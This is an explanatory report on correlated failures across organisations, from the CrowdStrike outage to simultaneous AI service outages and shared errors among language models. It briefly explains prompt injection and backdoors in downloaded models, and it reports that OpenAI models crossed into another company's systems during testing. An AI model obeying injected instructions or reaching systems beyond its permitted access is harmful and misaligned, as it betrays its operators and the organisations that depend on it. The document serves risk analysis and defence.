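# Protecting critical infrastructure and government systems from correlated AI failures before powerful models are widely released

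## What is a correlated failure, and why does it matter for essential services?

Correlated failures are failures that occur together in several organisations more often than chance would produce. The organisations usually share something, such as a supplier, a cloud service, a piece of software or an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The problem is most serious for critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, health care, finance, transport and communications, whose loss would seriously harm society. On 19 July 2024, one small file stopped computers in hospitals and airlines, which have little to do with each other from day to day, and in banks, shops, police forces and emergency call centres.

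### The CrowdStrike outage

The file came from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. Its product Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there can crash the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

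CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. New versions went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Attackers change their methods faster than this gradual rollout, so the company also sent configuration files with new patterns for the sensor to look for. These files contained no program code and skipped the gradual rollout.

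CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a feature added to its sensor in February 2024. The feature detects attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because the tests and the first patterns in real use all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up a 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike shipped two more patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in that field. The company's checking tool passed the file because it relied on the definition's 21 fields. On customers' machines the sensor then read past the end of the list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

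CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file could affect only Windows machines, not Macs or Linux machines, and only those that had a recent sensor and were online during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage did so much damage despite this small share because of who owned the machines. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said the firm's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states.

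During the CrowdStrike outage, airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled surgeries. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) records that the effect on emergency services varied from city to city. In Phoenix and Portland, people could still reach 911, but staff had to handle calls without their computerised dispatch systems. In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls did not get through, and the police gave out other numbers. Firefighters in Columbus could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. At a House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the incident had cost $5.4 billion.

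CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed, since many could not restart properly. At first, staff had to delete the file from each machine by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

Falcon contains AI models, but the faulty patterns were separate from them, and no AI model failed. This kind of failure had also happened before. Swalwell reminded the hearing that the security firm Symantec crashed its customers' Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007, and then began releasing its updates in increments. After July 2024, CrowdStrike adopted the same approach for its configuration files, using a staggered rollout in which a small share of machines gets an update first and the rest get it only if nothing breaks.

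### Common-mode failures and cascades

Failures at two organisations, A and B, are correlated if the probability of both failing is higher than the probability of A failing multiplied by the probability of B failing. A single coincidence is not enough to show this, because unrelated faults sometimes overlap by chance. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* notes that Microsoft's cloud service Azure had a separate fault at about the time of the CrowdStrike outage.

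Two mechanisms produce most correlation. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. In a cascade, a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. Engineers draw the line between them with some care. The IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces an international standard under which the failures must have the same direct cause and must not be "consequences of each other". (Strictly, "common cause" refers to the origin and "common mode" to the manner of failing, but components with a shared cause normally fail in the same manner, and the two names often stand for the same thing.)

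Power grids provide the classic examples of cascading failure. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) describes how the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States began when a tree short-circuited one transmission line. Software errors left the grid's operators unaware of the problem, and within hours it had grown into the largest blackout in the country's history. In 2011, trouble at a single substation in Arizona led to a major outage across Southern California within minutes. In both cases, isolating the first fault in time would have prevented the wider outage.

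The CrowdStrike outage had a different structure. Each machine carried its own copy of the flaw, so the hospitals' computers would have crashed even if every airline's had kept working. No barrier between airlines and hospitals could have helped, because the failure did not spread from one to the other. Correlated failure can therefore occur without any cascade, and an organisation that has carefully mapped which other organisations' failures could disrupt it may still miss this risk.

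The mechanisms can also combine. In February 2024, AT&T broke its own wireless network with a faulty update, disrupting public safety agencies that relied on it. This was a cascade because the failure spread from AT&T to its users, but the users also failed together because they shared a supplier. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with the CrowdStrike outage that July, when the company was updating software on its customers' computers rather than its own network.

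### Ten firms and one supplier

A small calculation shows why organisations tend to overlook this risk. Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. In the first case, the firms run separate systems and fail independently. In the second, all ten depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance of failing, and if it fails, all ten firms fail too.

| | Independent firms | One shared supplier |
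|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 90.4% | 99% |
| Chance that exactly one fails | 9.1% | 0 |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 1% |

The chance that all ten independent firms fail in a given year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is effectively never. With the shared supplier, all ten fail about once a century. But the first two rows are the same for both arrangements, and a firm that studies only its own risk sees only the first row. Counting failures across the whole group would also give the same average over a long enough period. For most of that period, the shared supplier would look like the better arrangement because it produces more years without failures.

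The difference matters when ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of one. Suppose, for illustration, that harm grows with the square of the number of firms down together, so that one failure causes 1 unit of harm and ten simultaneous failures cause 100. Expected harm is then about 0.11 units a year for the independent firms and 1 unit for those with the shared supplier. The supplier would have to fail about nine times less often than the firms' separate systems for expected harm to be equal. But each firm, considering only its own failures, would benefit from switching as soon as the supplier was even slightly more reliable.

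That gap between private and public interest underlay a disagreement at the House hearing. Meyers argued for "community immunity", in which each additional customer contributes data about attacks and a breach averted at one company protects all the others. Representative Bennie Thompson took the outage as evidence of the danger of vendor concentration and called for more diversity among suppliers. Meyers's point concerns how well a big supplier protects its customers, while Thompson's concerns how many of them go down when it fails. A large supplier may well be much better than ten small ones, but by the arithmetic above, being only somewhat better would not be enough to offset the risk of concentration.

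Real dependence falls between the two columns. Parametrix estimated that the outage had affected a quarter of the Fortune 500, or about 125 companies, which is less than half of the 298 that Meyers counted as customers. If both figures are right, many customers avoided significant harm. Claims about backup systems need the same scrutiny as claims of independence. A second server with the same sensor would have crashed too. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), part of an international vocabulary for electrical engineering, notes that the possibility of a common cause makes redundancy less effective.

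### Why failing together costs more

An organisation in trouble normally relies on others that are still working. Passengers from a cancelled flight rebook with another airline, and an ambulance goes to another hospital. If the other airline and hospital have the same fault, these substitutes are unavailable when demand for them is highest. The 911 centres in Phoenix and Portland could continue by hand because the update had not affected the telephone network that brought them calls.

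Repair capacity runs short in the same way. Suppose the ten firms share enough technicians to restore two firms at once. If the firms fail independently, three or more fail in the same year only about once in 9,000 years, and even then probably not in the same week. With the shared supplier, all ten need technicians at the same time once a century.

When a major outage hits an American electricity company, it relies heavily on workers borrowed through a mutual assistance scheme from "other companies in unaffected areas" (EEI, *Mutual Assistance 5 Things to Know*, an industry association leaflet). Stockton's *Superstorm Sandy* (2016) examines the scheme's greatest success, the response to the storm that struck the east coast in October 2012. Eighty utilities from across the country sent tens of thousands of workers, and within two weeks 99% of the customers who could receive power had it back.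 No single utility could justify keeping that many workers for such a rare event.

Stockton worries that this success depended on geography. The companies that sent crews knew that the storm could not reach them. In a nationwide cyber attack, no company would have that assurance, and chief executives would have good reason to keep their skilled people at home. The skills needed also transfer less well between companies. Restringing a power line is much the same job everywhere, but utilities differ widely in their operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals), and restoring it takes training specific to each company. The industry has since set up a voluntary mutual assistance programme for cyber incidents. APPA, the association of publicly owned utilities, tells members that they can choose when and how to take part, and nobody yet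 knows how many would help if they expected to be attacked themselves.

Natural disasters provide firmer evidence about what happens when emergencies overlap. In 2017 three large hurricanes and the California wildfires followed one another within months. GAO's *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the federal emergency agency had to move staff already working on other disasters to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. At the peak, 54% of its deployed staff were in roles for which they did not hold the agency's "Qualified" title. A nationwide shortage of debris-removal contractors delayed the first step of recovery. Some of the trouble in Puerto Rico arose because the island is remote and the storm had wrecked its own emergency services. But the shortages of staff and contractors are what one would expect when several places draw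 on the same reserve.

Where outside help may not come, the alternative is hardening, which means changing a system in advance so that it breaks less easily, fails less badly and recovers faster. These aims can conflict. The National Academies give the example of a flood barrier around a transformer, which keeps water out but also blocks the heavy equipment crews need if the transformer fails anyway.

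### Two dangers from AI

AI can cause correlated failure in two ways. In one, an AI system that many organisations depend on stops working or gives wrong answers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how one model beneath hundreds of applications becomes a single point of failure. For example, a systematic bias in a leading language model would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once. The argument is conceptual rather than based on measurement, but it identifies a kind of failure that is harder to notice than the computer crashes in the CrowdStrike case, which were obvious within seconds. A loan officer who receives a plausible wrong answer has no reason to suspect that others are receiving it too.

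In the other, someone uses an AI capability against many organisations. The model need not malfunction, since misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended" (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). The victims may not use AI at all, but they share ordinary software with the same vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a software update that removes it. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits can help attackers or defenders, and the outcome depends largely on whether defenders install patches before they are attacked. This became a practical concern in October 2026, with the emergency over PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

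Accidents and attacks can both spread through widely used software. The reporter John Curran quotes GAO's comparison of the CrowdStrike crash, a human error, with the SolarWinds attack of 2019, in which intruders targeted widely used network-management software instead of attacking federal agencies directly. The remedies differ, however. An organisation needs a way to keep operating when a shared AI system fails, while defenders against misuse need time. One proposal for giving them time is staged release, in which the developer gives a powerful model first to selected users, so that they can find and repair flaws in essential systems, and later to wider groups. Staged release does little for organisations that will all come to depend on the model after its release. It also presses them to install many patches quickly, which is risky. The CrowdStrike file that crashed 8.5 million machines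 in July 2024 was a routine security update that had skipped the gradual rollout.

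## How can one AI system's failure reach many organisations at once?

Organisations use AI models in two main ways. Many send requests over the internet to a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own or rented computers. Others download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and run it themselves. In CAS's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, a magazine article about a 2025 meeting of insurance actuaries, the security analyst Matthew Berninger compares the first to going to a shop and the second to having the shop deliver. If a supplier's service goes down, all the organisations that rely on it lose access to the model at the same time. A fault in an open-weight model is present in every downloaded copy and stays there until the organisation running that copy removes it.

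Failure can reach many organisations by at least six routes.

| Route | What the organisations share | How fast failure spreads | Would users notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | The supplier's servers and login systems | Minutes | Yes, at once |
| Faulty update | The version and settings that the supplier runs | Seconds to days, depending on the rollout | Yes if the service stops, often not if answers only get worse |
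| Same wrong answer everywhere | The model's parameters | It need not spread, because every copy has the flaw from the start | Rarely |
| One manipulation that works on every deployment | The model's weakness to a certain input | As fast as an attacker can send the input | Often not |
| Withdrawal of access | The supplier's permission | As soon as the decision takes effect | Yes |
| Fault in the cloud beneath several suppliers | Data centres, networks and power | Minutes, with knock-on faults for hours | Yes, but they may not know why |

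### When the service stops

AI services often go down. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted four incidents at OpenAI in four days in July 2026, when the company's platform had 900 million weekly users. Outages also affect people who have never dealt with the AI supplier. *2025-09-10* (2025), an incident record from the software development platform GitLab, reports that an outage at Anthropic raised the error rate of GitLab's own AI requests to 17.66%.

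An AI system can fail for many organisations at once even when the model is not at fault. In one incident, OpenAI made a configuration change that did not match the running version of an internal service. The service could no longer retrieve essential user data, which disrupted logins. Some users had errors twice in one night in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models.

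Sometimes the fault starts with one of the AI company's own suppliers. OpenAI reported that on 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at one of its infrastructure providers cut traffic to and from one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. Full recovery took nearly seven hours.

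An organisation that spreads its risk among several suppliers can still lose them together if they rely on the same cloud. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, a note by Tauschek from the consultancy Info-Tech, gives the example of Google Cloud in June 2025. Google copied a policy update with blank fields around the world within seconds, triggering a software defect that caused errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that delivers and protects websites, also lost several services, including one for running AI models, because part of its storage relied on a third party that failed in the same incident. Customers who had bought from both companies therefore did not have two independent systems. In October 2025, a defect in Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT and the messaging services Slack and Snapchat.

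AI suppliers with no equipment in common can still overload each other. Suppose two suppliers each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 130. If one fails and its customers' software switches to the other, the remaining supplier receives 200 requests a second, and at least 70 of them fail. Software often retries failed requests automatically, so the supplier may receive 270 in the next second. Tauschek warns that one supplier's outage could cascade in this way just when the industry is relying on its rival as a backup.

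Access can also end deliberately, as it did under the restrictions of June 2026. The supplier may change its policy, or a government may order it to stop serving certain users. To users, this looks like an outage, but there may be no engineers working to restore access, so a plan that relies on waiting may fail. Organisations that have downloaded a model can keep running it, because nobody can recall their copies.

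### When the service keeps running

Three faults in the systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and early September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, snowan's summary of Anthropic's own report, dates the first fault to 5 August and the other two to 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased the traffic affected. Fixes went out between 2 and 18 September, the last more than six weeks after the first fault appeared.

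Anthropic served Claude through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, on three kinds of chip. That variety protects against some hardware failures, but here it made diagnosis harder because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the company as saying this created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause."

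Those faults lay in how Anthropic ran its models. A flaw in a model's parameters could be even harder to find, because there might be no date when the model's performance got worse. Suppose a model gets one in 1,000 cases of a certain type wrong, and 200 organisations each give it 100 of these cases a month. Each organisation gets about one error every ten months, while together they get 20 a month. Nobody sees that total unless the organisations pool their reports or the supplier looks for the errors. Whether a second model would catch them depends on how often different models err in the same way, which researchers have measured.

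An outage is easier to handle than a silent error because people notice it and can switch to a fallback, meaning a tested way to keep the service running without the failed component. After an outage, an organisation can also list the requests that failed and run them again, whereas after silent errors it must work out which past decisions to reopen, and it cannot undo some of them, such as a treatment already given. This difference also matters to insurers. CAS cites the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's argument that cyber losses have a lower ceiling than other catastrophes because people can usually reverse the damage. Jess Fung, who heads cyber analytics at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, sees AI errors as a possible exception.

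Manipulation is also hard to notice. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Deployments of the same model tend to react similarly to the same text, so an attacker can test attacks on a private account or a downloaded copy, then use what worked against many organisations. The attack won't work everywhere, because each organisation adds its own instructions, filters and permissions, and some of these will block it. Repair depends on whether the supplier hosts the model or organisations run downloaded copies, which is Berninger's distinction between the shop and the delivery. A supplier that hosts a model can add a defence for all its customers at once. If a downloaded model has a weakness or a deliberately planted backdoor, every organisation that runs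 it has to act separately.

### From advice to action

All six routes are more dangerous when the AI system is an agent, which carries out tasks on other computer systems, than when it only gives advice. Someone has to read advice before anything happens. That person may miss an error, but people in different organisations will act on the advice at different times, and some will refuse. If agents have permission to act without approval, they will all take the same wrong action within seconds of being asked.

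Even a plain outage does more harm when it interrupts an agent than when it costs a chatbot user a reply. An agent's failed request may represent several minutes of work, as Tauschek points out, with some changes made and others not. For example, an agent at a waterworks may be told to raise a pump's speed by 10%. If the connection drops after the pump has received the command but before the agent has recorded it, the agent may send the command again when service returns, and the pump will run about 21% faster than it did originally. An instruction to set the pump to a stated speed would have been safe to repeat. This is a nuisance with one agent, but an outage at a large supplier could stop thousands of agents halfway through their work at the same moment, and they could then all restart together.

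An agent may also access systems that its operator did not intend it to reach. OpenAI has reported that during testing, its models crossed from OpenAI's systems into another company's.

### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues classify the systemic risks of AI by where they arise. They distinguish four levels:

1. Single-model risks come from the failure of one model or platform that many organisations have adopted.
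2. Multi-model risks come from several models failing in step, for example because their developers used similar training data or architectures. Financial institutions with such models might all react to a shock in the same way and make the market more volatile.
3. Model-platform risks arise when a large platform builds in an AI system that spreads harmful material or creates feedback loops. The example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent on a large scale.
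4. Model-institution risks arise when governments, police forces or financial firms build AI into important decisions. A predictive policing system that learns from biased records can entrench the bias through its influence on where resources go.

Most of the routes in the table belong to the first level. The classification helps show that harm can build up without any malfunction an engineer would recognise, especially at the third and fourth levels. It is less useful for tracing equipment faults. For example, two unrelated models that run in the same data centre may fail together, but this fits the second level only loosely, because the causes Hacker and colleagues give for models failing together are mostly similarities between the models. Someone who compared only training data and architectures would judge the two models independent and overlook their shared power supply.

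### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Pacific time, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted while they were still going on that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The companies' statements and status pages, as relayed by Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, give this sequence, in UTC:

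| Service | Began | Ended | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | about 17:00 | Outage at the company's computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | about 14:43 | 16:55 | Routing error, fixed at about 15:17, with more errors later |

Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a monitoring firm's copy of Anthropic's updates, shows that the company had identified the cause by 13:41, but users continued to have trouble for another two and a half hours. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows OpenAI's first notice at 14:58, a quarter of an hour after the routing error began. By then, anyone who had switched from Claude to ChatGPT might have lost both. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the status page of Duke University's IT office, records trouble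 with both suppliers that day. According to Tauschek, outside monitoring also showed about half an hour of failures in Google's Gemini, though Google listed no incident.

The case for a shared cause is strongest for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other and have a known physical link. *Colossus 1*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centres, describes a Memphis site whose chips belong to SpaceXAI and whose entire capacity Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use. After the outage, SpaceXAI apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them. A week later, 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese news report that draws on the American outlet The Information, attributed the outage to construction work that hit a power line. The report named Anthropic and Google among the affected customers and said SpaceXAI's first two data centres had opened with a fraction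 of the backup equipment usual at large cloud companies.

A common cause for the Claude and Grok failures is likely, but it is unproven because Anthropic did not confirm the link and also rents computing from several other companies. ChatGPT's case is different because its trouble began more than an hour later and OpenAI gave a separate explanation, a routing error. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a theory among X users that people switching from Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT. That would be the cascade Tauschek warns of, but a routing error can happen without a surge in demand.

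The three outages could also have overlapped by chance. Suppose that each service has a three-hour disruption once a week on average, independently of the others. Each is then down for 3 of the week's 168 hours, or 1.8% of the time. Two of them will overlap about every nine weeks. For all three to overlap, one must fail while the other two are already down, which happens about 3 × 0.018² times a week, or once in 20 years. If each service has two disruptions a week instead, all three overlap about once in two and a half years, so the estimate depends heavily on the disruption rate, which varies from month to month. If Claude and Grok did fail together because of Memphis, the only coincidence is a fault at OpenAI in the same three and a half hours. At one disruption a week, the chance of that is about 2%, which is low for any particular morning, but mornings without such a coincidence are not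 reported.

### The insurers' objection

Insurance analysts have argued that AI is not yet one of the dangers that could hit thousands of companies at once. The modelling firm CyberCube defines a single point of failure as a cyber incident on a shared technology that may disrupt the operations of many companies. Analysts at Guy Carpenter consulted CyberCube and its rival Cyence and concluded that AI alone does not create one, CAS reports. Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter said this was because companies had not adopted AI broadly enough and losing it would not cut their revenue by enough. The analysts instead expected AI to make ordinary cyber attacks more frequent and more severe.

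The September 2026 outages mostly support them on loss of service. Three leading suppliers failed on the same morning, and the press reported that people could not reach chatbots and coding tools. Nobody reported anything like the grounded flights and cancelled surgeries of July 2024. But both of McCauley's reasons describe how companies used AI in 2025, and they weaken as organisations adopt it more widely and hand it more of their work. Berninger himself acknowledged "some aggregation risk from ChatGPT going down".

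The single point of failure in the Memphis outage was a data centre, which would have been one with or without AI. But a company that bought from both Anthropic and SpaceXAI, expecting them to fail separately, was still exposed to both failing at once.

The objection is much weaker against the quieter routes, because CyberCube's definition is based on disrupted operations and a wrong answer disrupts nothing at the time. The analysts do see losses from these routes, but under other kinds of insurance, such as when investors sue a company officer over a decision made with a model's help. Berninger also granted that a bug or backdoor in a downloaded model enters every organisation that installs it. He argued that attacks using language models do not hit a thousand organisations at once, but that an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation". That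 reasoning fits attackers who use AI as a tool, but it fits less well when the AI model is the target, because one working manipulation may then succeed wherever the model is used.

A withdrawal of access may fall outside the definition because no technology has failed. McCauley's test of lost revenue also suits companies better than public services. An emergency call centre earns nothing from the calls it answers, so an hour without its dispatch system would hardly count under this test.

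## Does using several AI models prevent shared errors?

A hospital keeps a backup generator because two power sources that each fail rarely should almost never fail on the same day. Using several AI models might similarly reduce the risk from monoculture, the reliance of many organisations on the same or very similar models or software. An organisation could put each question to several models from different companies and take the majority answer, or have one model check another's work. This helps less if the models often make the same mistakes.

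### The arithmetic of redundancy

Imagine that a power company averages forecasts of tomorrow's demand from n models. Each model's error has variance s², a measure of how widely its errors scatter. Every pair of errors has correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average is then

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If each model's error has variance s² and any two models' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average error across n models is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², divided by n². If r is 0, averaging ten models cuts the variance to a tenth of s². If r is 0.3, the variance is still 37% of s² with ten models and 30% with a million. Adding more models never reduces it below r·s².

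A panel of n models with correlation r is worth only n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. By this formula, their correlation would be about 0.44.

Voting has a similar limit. If three models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If half of each model's errors are instead common to all three, they all fail together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each model must err independently 5.3% of the time to keep its overall error rate at 10%. These independent errors add about 0.8 percentage points to the majority's error rate,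 bringing it to about 5.8%.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors common to all |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

Voting still helps in the second case, but much less. The last row matters most to an organisation that treats agreement as confirmation. A unanimous answer is almost certainly right when errors are independent, but no more reliable than any other majority answer when errors are shared.

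### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

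Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, joint failures would have occurred on only about 127 tests, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain them. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

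People who never communicate can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that a tenth of cases are hard, that two programs are each wrong on 1% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and that their errors are independent within each group. Each program is wrong 5.9% of the time overall, so someone who ignored the difference in difficulty would expect both to be wrong in 0.35% of cases. They are actually both wrong in 2.5%, about seven times as many, and nearly all of those cases are hard.

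Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and did not show that N-version programming never works. They argued that engineers who assume the versions fail independently will overestimate how reliable the combined system is.

### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding systems, which ran 23 models in total, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

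In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. That ratio of 3.7, compared with the students' ten, understates how strongly the AI systems' errors are correlated, because one very poor program failed 10,469 tests and accounts for about three quarters of the coincidences expected by chance. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently.

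Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than needed to contain them, so the program wrongly reports that they do not fit. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' systems failed on these conditions. The exception was OpenAI's Codex, whose admitted programs passed every test.

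Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. However, one very poor program contributes 218 of the 387, and the other 47 average only 173. Of the groups, 68% never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419. Voting almost entirely removed the faults found in only one program, but it left the common mistake in place whenever two members of a group had made it.

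*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, also found shared failures. It had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 66% of the remaining pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, rising to 72% on unusual inputs such as those of maximum size.

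Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Using different models therefore helped considerably, while changing the programming language helped a little and rewording the prompt hardly helped at all. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 98% alone and 97% with its best partner.

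Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Comparing only which tests each program failed would have overstated the programs' diversity.

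### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

When two models are both wrong, the user can still notice a problem if their answers differ, but models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that two models that were both wrong on HELM, a set of multiple-choice tests, chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for legal questions. In that study, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but voting provides no way to identify which model is right.

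Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. A fair comparison has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Goel and colleagues therefore used a measure of the form

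(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and refined it to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to take account of each model's confidence. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers, so that copying within a company could not explain the result. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a problem for any organisation that has one model check another.

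The evidence on this trend is mixed. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the other models, possibly because models that are weak at programming share simple errors that strong ones avoid. On one problem, for example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models wrote none. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, where good models may all choose from the same few plausible wrong options. The trend may therefore depend on the task, and neither study covers the strongest models now on sale.

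Even if errors do become more correlated, better models can still fail together less often. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and the correlation between their errors is r, both accept it with probability

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8% of false claims. If each accepts 5% and the correlation is 0.6, both accept 3.1%. Joint failures are rarer with the more accurate pair, but the second model misses 62% of the first one's errors instead of 44%. An organisation that switches to better models should expect fewer mistakes, but it should also expect the second model to catch a smaller share of the first one's errors.

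Using models from different suppliers can reduce shared errors only slightly, or not at all. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. By the formula, at an error rate of 20%, cutting the correlation by 0.1 reduces shared errors about as much as lowering both models' error rates to 17.4%. Switching to a slightly less accurate model from another family may therefore bring no improvement.

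### A simulated market

In financial markets, unlike in the experiments so far, one model's mistake can change the problem that the next one faces, because every trade moves the price that other traders see. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies AI traders in this setting. It builds on earlier theory about monoculture, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 proof that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is better than each alternative.

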